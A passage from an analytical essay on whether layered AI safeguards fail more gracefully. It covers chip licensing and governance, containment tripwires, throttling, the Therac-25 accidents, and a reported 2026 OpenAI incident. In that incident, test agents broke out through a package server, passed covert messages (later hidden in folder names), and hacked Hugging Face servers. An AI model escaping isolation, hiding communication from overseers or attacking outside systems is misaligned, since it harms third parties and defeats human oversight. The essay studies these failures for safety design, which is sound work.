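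Unwillingness to pay is the clearest shared weakness because it does not depend on how either layer works. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1% to 2% would be a significant burden for developers in ordinary circumstances. That threshold might be 5% if regulations required the hardware, or 20% if senior leaders strongly supported it. Software monitoring can be expensive too, so a company trying to save money could cut both layers.

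### An order to switch both off

A company's managers can order their staff to disable the software safeguards. Whether the hardware limits survive depends on who controls the licences and updates. If the managers' own government has sole control of these and wants the company to move faster, it could remove both layers at once.

If several governments had to sign any change to the chips' rules, no single government could cancel the limits, although it could start making chips without them. That would take time, and other governments might notice.

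Binding rules have a serious weakness, because a state that secretly learned to bypass them could refuse to approve changes, leaving its rivals' chips restricted while its own were free. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable. A government could abandon such an agreement more easily, but the others could respond as soon as they found out.

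The number of required signatures also creates a direct trade-off. If a licence needs k signatures from n authorities, a thief must obtain k keys to forge one. But n − k + 1 authorities can block every licence by refusing to sign. With five authorities, the choices look like this:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Keys a thief must obtain | Refusals that block all licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
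| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Making licences harder to forge also makes them easier to withhold. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that disabling someone's chips would require all of them to agree. This protects owners well against coercion, but a dishonest owner could get a licence from a single friendly government, and a thief could forge licences with a single stolen key. O'Gara and colleagues treat who should issue licences as a mainly political question and call for research into systems that let several parties issue them.

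### Surveillance, coercion and distrust

People who might have to use these chips have good reasons to worry about who controls them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much information and power could monitor people excessively, obstruct legitimate business or restrict personal freedom. Ansari adds that large AI companies might influence the rules to keep out competitors, and that authoritarian governments could use the system against their critics.

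Countries that import advanced chips also worry that the few states that dominate the supply, led by the United States, could use a remote off-switch to pressure them. Ansari considers this political objection a bigger obstacle to remote disablement than the technology.

Distrust can remove both layers. A country that expects its supplier to spy on it or shut it down may develop its own chips and run whatever software it likes. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's domestic industry. Safeguards for owners therefore also help the authorities, since the controls only work if owners are willing to install them.

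Open designs address the fear of hidden functions by letting outside experts examine the design. Aarne and Petrie argue that buyers of commercial chips are poorly equipped to judge the chips' security, and they point to two open-source root-of-trust projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible starting points. However, open projects usually have limited funding.

Physical limits on communication offer stronger protection against surveillance. Davidad wants every core function to work behind a data diode, so that no data can leave the machine. For instance, a chip could establish its location from authenticated satellite signals without sending anything out. An authority could still refuse to renew the chip's licence, but it could not secretly use the licensing system to read the owner's data. However, a remote inspector could not get any data from the chip either.

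Aarne and Petrie also argue that a system for verifying claims gives governments less power than one that enforces rules, because the owner would know what information each check revealed and could refuse an illegal request. Aarne and Petrie would limit enforcement to specialised AI chips, excluding phones and personal computers. These restrictions are useful, but a government that can punish refusal could make a voluntary check compulsory in practice.

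The remaining reply is to set some limits that later updates cannot change. Aarne and Petrie compare these to a bill of rights. A chip might always allow any computation in a sufficiently small cluster, or permanently allow a model that the authorities had once approved as safe. Davidad similarly proposes updates that irreversibly rule out certain future restrictions. But if the authorities later discovered that an approved model was dangerous, they could not use the chips to stop it.

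Another option is a ratchet, which lets rules become looser but never stricter. It would protect owners from new demands, but an authority would have to start with strict rules and could not tighten them in response to new dangers. More selective protections are hard to write in a form that a chip can check. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on future rules that favour or disadvantage particular states. A limit on a certain type of chip or model might appear neutral but mainly affect one country, and the chip could not detect whether that was the purpose.

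## Does a layered system fail more gracefully than a single control?

Shared keys, updates and rules make a combined system more likely to fail, but two systems that fail equally often can do very different amounts of harm. How gracefully a system fails once its first layer has failed depends on four measures: harm, time to detection, room to respond and recovery.

A layered system that survives the loss of a layer does not always fail gracefully. In the Goldsboro accident that Ee and colleagues describe, the last switch prevented a disaster, but nobody had a chance to act when the other three safety mechanisms failed. If that switch had failed too, the extra layers would have made no difference to the outcome.

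### A second barrier with an alarm

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) describe how to build a container for testing AI systems that might try to escape. They checked security records and found that researchers had discovered critical vulnerabilities in every major sandbox and virtual machine within the previous two years. They assumed that any single barrier would have bugs, so they proposed surrounding the AI with several barriers of different kinds.

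The barriers are nested, so the AI cannot probe an outer one until it has broken through those inside it. Detectors check for code running where it shouldn't, preferably from the outer layers, where they would be harder for the AI to disable. If they find any, the developers shut the system down and the AI has to start again.

A second barrier leaves time to respond after the first is breached, if the breach is detected. Suppose an AI needs ten days to get through each barrier, and a detector takes two days to notice a breach. With one barrier, the alarm sounds two days after the AI escapes, but with two it sounds eight days before. Without a detector, the second barrier would only delay the escape from day 10 to day 20.

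This advantage disappears if the same flaw opens both barriers, which is why Babcock and colleagues want them to be of different kinds.

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues called the detectors tripwires and divided them into two kinds. A technical tripwire checks something that can be detected without understanding the AI's thoughts, such as whether it has modified its own code. A semantic tripwire looks for signs of a particular plan, such as one to deceive the developers. They thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires, because nobody knew what algorithms advanced AI would use. OpenAI's monitors now read models' written reasoning for a similar purpose.

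Babcock and colleagues did not test the design in their guidelines. They also noted that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to be giving false alarms, a weakness that more barriers would not fix.

### Slowing a system or letting it stop

A chip that can slow down gives its operator an alternative to a complete shutdown. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* tested several ways to slow Nvidia's A100 accelerator in simulation. Restricting one part of the chip's memory system to an eighth of its normal capacity or speed reduced performance by up to 80%. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

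Slowing a chip to a fifth of its normal speed makes an hour's work take five hours, which gives the operator four more hours to investigate. Anyone who wanted to keep the original pace would have to switch to a weaker model, which would probably be less dangerous. A full shutdown would stop the threat more reliably, but it would also stop any harmless work on the same chip.

A throttle is also a more proportionate response to doubtful evidence. Staff may be reluctant to stop an expensive job over one ambiguous alert, but slowing it for a few hours costs much less if the alert is wrong. However, slowing the chip does little against a quick attack, because ten seconds of work would still take only fifty seconds.

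Off-switches that disable a chip unless its licence is regularly renewed can limit harm even if nobody detects anything. If each licence covers three days' work, a thief can get at most three days' use from a stolen chip without breaking its security.

The same rule stops honest owners when their licences fail to arrive. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so operators have time to restore a broken connection. If they can't, they could use a satellite link or carry the licences on a storage device. He acknowledges that flaws in the security blocks could also prevent legitimate use.

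Failing closed is therefore graceful only if the people who depend on a system can manage without it for a while. In February 1987, after a cancer-treatment machine had given six patients massive overdoses, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the manufacturer to recommend that hospitals stop using it for routine treatment. But the FDA allowed exceptions for patients whose need for treatment outweighed the risk.

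### How the Therac-25 overdosed its patients

The machine was the Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Its history is useful here because an earlier model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software faults but also an extra layer of hardware protection. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, government documents and correspondence.

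The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed much of their energy. A rotating turntable put the right equipment in front of the beam for each type of treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the high-current beam came on, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

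The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against unsafe operation. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and did not duplicate all the older hardware. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It listed the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode as four in a billion, with no explanation of where the number came from.

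AECL installed 11 of the machines, and six accidents followed. A typical treatment was about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose and outcome | Early response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 rads; the patient lost the use of her arm | AECL told the hospital that the fault its physicist suspected was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rads; serious hip injury | AECL blamed a switch, but could not reproduce the failure |
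| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower; lasting skin damage | AECL said the machine could not have caused it |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rads; the patient died five months later | AECL's engineers suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | At least 4,000 rads; the patient died three weeks later | The hospital's physicist reproduced the fault |
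| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads; the patient died in April | AECL found a second software fault |

The first Tyler accident began with an ordinary typing mistake:

1. The operator entered "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She finished within about eight seconds.
2. The program was still setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. It had stopped checking for changes partway through, so it kept the beam settings for X-rays.
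3. Another part of the program did register the change and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The screen said the beam was ready, and the operator turned it on.
5. The radiation overwhelmed the detectors, which then reported a dose far below the one prescribed. The machine displayed "Malfunction 54" and paused.
6. A pause normally meant a minor problem, so the operator pressed a key to continue. The patient, who was trying to get up, received another dose.

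The detectors were supposed to catch a wrong dose, but the overdose itself made them give a false reading. The operator could not see or hear the patient either, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

A different fault caused the second Yakima accident, and repairing the one behind the Tyler accidents would not have removed it. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position, and zero meant no check was needed. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator gave the command to set up the machine at that moment, the program skipped the check.

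### Interlocks that protected patients and hid the fault

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy centre, looked for the same fault in the centre's Therac-20. The machine had been blowing fuses and tripping circuit breakers since the centre acquired it, sometimes three times a week when new students were using it, then not at all for months. Borger found that students edited the treatment settings in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits triggered the fault that had caused the overdoses in Tyler.

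The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time. This is close to a natural experiment, since the same fault occurred with and without an independent hardware layer:

| Measure | Therac-20, with interlocks | Therac-25, relying on software |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Blown fuses and interrupted sessions | Two deaths at Tyler |
| Detection | The machine stopped at once, but nobody found the cause for years | The hospital's physicist found the cause after the second overdose |
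| Room to respond | The beam stayed off, so nobody had to react | Less than a second for the first dose |
| Recovery | Reset the machine | Two years or more to complete AECL's corrective plan; no remedy for the dead |

The interlocks were far better on three of the measures, but their effect on detection was mixed. Although they reacted immediately, they also removed the main reason to investigate by preventing injuries. Leveson and Turner say users did not recognise the Therac-20's software faults until after the Therac-25 accidents because the Therac-20's interlocks had prevented any injuries. AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25, which lacked the same protection.

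The case therefore supports having a hardware layer but also shows that such a layer can hide danger. This was avoidable, because each blown fuse was evidence that something had gone wrong, and an engineer who investigated every one might have found the fault years earlier. Leveson and Turner recommend that companies keep records of possible hazards and investigate any sign of a problem that might lead to an accident. For an AI system, this would mean treating every harmful answer that only the last filter catches as a failure of the earlier layers.

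AECL's final corrections restored some of the missing hardware. One new circuit shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software. The FDA official Ed Miller could not say with certainty that AECL had found every software problem, but he was confident that the new hardware and software features would prevent catastrophic results. The simplest argument that layered systems fail more gracefully is that a backup can limit the damage from faults nobody has found.

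The Therac interlocks checked the beam directly, and circuits on an AI chip can likewise check the conditions needed to cap computation or block an unlicensed chip. The analogy does not extend to harmful answers, because a chip cannot recognise them.

*The Therac-25*, a later article by Leveson on the case, adds that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A guarantee processor that runs updatable rules would have this weakness, but a fixed counter would not.

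### Hidden faults, false confidence and complexity

A layer can also fail unnoticed while another keeps working, so the operator may believe there are two working layers when there is only one. Suppose a hardware check breaks at random once every two years on average, and nobody notices until the next test. If engineers test and repair it every month, it will be out of action about 2% of the time. With yearly tests, that rises to about 21%.

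Trust in a backup can also make people slower to recognise a failure. The Tyler operator testified that she had heard about "so many safety mechanisms" in training that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, so operators had also learned to treat warnings as routine.

After the Hamilton accident, AECL modified the switches and software, then claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient at Yakima developed a strange burn a few months later, the hospital's medical physicist did not believe the machine was responsible, partly because of the added safety devices and AECL's claim. AECL also told the hospital that it knew of no similar injuries. The added protection gave the staff a reason to suspect other causes, including the patient's heating pad.

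Adding layers also makes a system more complex, which is another drawback. When AECL described a new interlock for the turntable, it swapped the high and low electrical signals, and the FDA caught the mistake. A layer built with that kind of error could block safe treatments and allow unsafe ones, so engineers need to check each new safeguard as carefully as the system it protects.

Like a layered system, a single control can break silently, and its operators can trust it too much. But only a layered system can keep working normally after losing a layer, which makes the loss easy to miss. Layering can therefore reduce harm but make failures harder to detect, unless every layer sends status reports and someone reads them.

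### OpenAI's incidents in July and September 2026

In 2026, a layered system at OpenAI raised alarms during a test of how well the company's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally restrict such work, so it relied mainly on isolation and security monitoring.

The isolation included a server called Artifactory, which supplied approved software packages so that the agents would not need direct internet access. But the server itself could reach the internet, and the agents got out mainly by exploiting flaws in it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents also used it to exchange messages they were not supposed to send.

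The company had several chances to stop the agents before they attacked Hugging Face:

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and disallowed internet access | The leaders who handled the early July breach were unaware of the message board |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
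| 4–5 July | Agent activity crashed the server, and another alert followed | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked known weaknesses |
| 7–8 July | Tests resumed, and agents regained internet access the next day through a different flaw | The tests continued |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, then connected its agents to the attack |

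The detection time depends on what counts as detection. A tool raised an alert within about a day of the June breach, and responders found the message board. But OpenAI did not begin containing the agents until 20 July, 23 days after that alert and nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

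The monitoring layer quickly exposed the breach of the inner layer, as Babcock and colleagues had hoped. But in June people judged the alert too minor to justify stopping the test, which was close to the failure Babcock and colleagues had warned about. Even a very fast emergency switch would not have helped, because people saw no need to use one.

The July repair resembled AECL's switch repair. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted its tests, and the agents found another within a day. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, but the agents soon made a new one by putting messages in folder names.

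By the time OpenAI acted, agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some had also copied private test data into a public dataset, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Other people may have copied that data before anyone could remove it. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or services.

OpenAI limited further harm by stopping the tests, revoking credentials and quarantining the weights of the main model involved. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alert of 19 July. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Hugging Face's defences may therefore have limited the damage before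 OpenAI's did.

The account of OpenAI's own detection has little independent confirmation. The company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period ends six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses in its products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe, but these tests did not use them.

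OpenAI's timeline does not describe any chip-level control detecting the agents or limiting the harm. A licence check probably would not have helped on the company's own authorised machines, but a throttle might have, because staff who thought the June alert was too weak to justify stopping the test might have agreed to slow the agents while they investigated. This is speculative, and slower chips would not necessarily slow an attack by the same factor, since agents spend some of their time waiting for other computers.

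In September, a model in training gained limited internet access, a narrower failure of isolation than the one in July. The restricted access suggests that the immediate harm was smaller, but it is weak evidence of graceful failure because even a limited connection can lead to serious damage if nobody notices it for long enough. As in July, the failure was in a software-configured network boundary.

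These incidents are evidence that software layers can expose a breach and still fail to stop it in time. They cannot show whether adding hardware makes a system fail more gracefully, because none of them involved a proposed hardware layer.

### A test that could settle the matter

Researchers could test whether a layered system fails more gracefully by disabling each layer in a working system and comparing the results with those of a single control. The two should impose the same total burden, counting staff time, computing power and delays for legitimate users. Otherwise, the layered system might do better simply because it used more resources.

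Theft of model weights, which would also suit a test of whether the layers fail independently, is a good place to start. Researchers could use dummy weights on an isolated cluster:

1. Build a layered version with a network barrier, a monitor, and a key service that releases the weights only to an attested program.
2. Build a second version that spends the same total on one control, such as a very strict network barrier.
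3. Let both run ordinary work for several months, so that staff develop normal habits and have time to become complacent.
4. Disable one layer at a time without warning the staff, then launch the same attacks on both versions. The attackers should be free to adapt.
5. Repeat the test with pairs of layers and with shared failures, such as a stolen signing key.
6. Restore the system and record what it took.

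Researchers should also vary how a layer fails. Switching it off openly tests whether people respond to a clear alarm. Making it falsely report that it is working tests for silent faults that a backup can hide. Making it reject valid requests tests how much disruption failing closed causes. Researchers should count wrongly blocked work as harm, particularly because combined safeguards can refuse more harmless requests than separate tests predict.

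For each failure, testers would measure how much of the weights left the cluster, how long staff took to notice, whether there was still time to prevent the loss, and how long the system took to return to safe operation. OpenAI's July incident suggests recording two detection times, one for the first alert and one for when somebody understood it well enough to act.

Disabling the only control in the second version would leave no protection, so that version would almost always lose a simple comparison. A fair test therefore also has to estimate how often each failure would occur in normal use. Suppose that losing all protection for a month causes 100 units of harm, and that losing one of two layers causes 10:

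| Failure | Share of months | Harm | Average harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single control fails | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Only the first layer fails | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Only the second layer fails | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Both layers fail | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 |

In this hypothetical case, the layered system causes about 14 units of harm per failure, compared with 100 for the single control, but it fails so much more often that it causes 50% more harm overall. An operator might still prefer it if a loss of 100 would be irreversible and ten losses of 10 would not. The worst case is a loss of 100 for both systems, so that preference would rest on the layered system's lower probability of reaching it, 0.5% compared with 1%.

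The case that a layered system fails more gracefully than a single control would be strong if the layered system allowed less harm and people understood its faults sooner, even when a layer failed silently. The case would be weak if staff responded more slowly because they trusted the backup, or if nobody noticed that one layer had failed until the second failed too.
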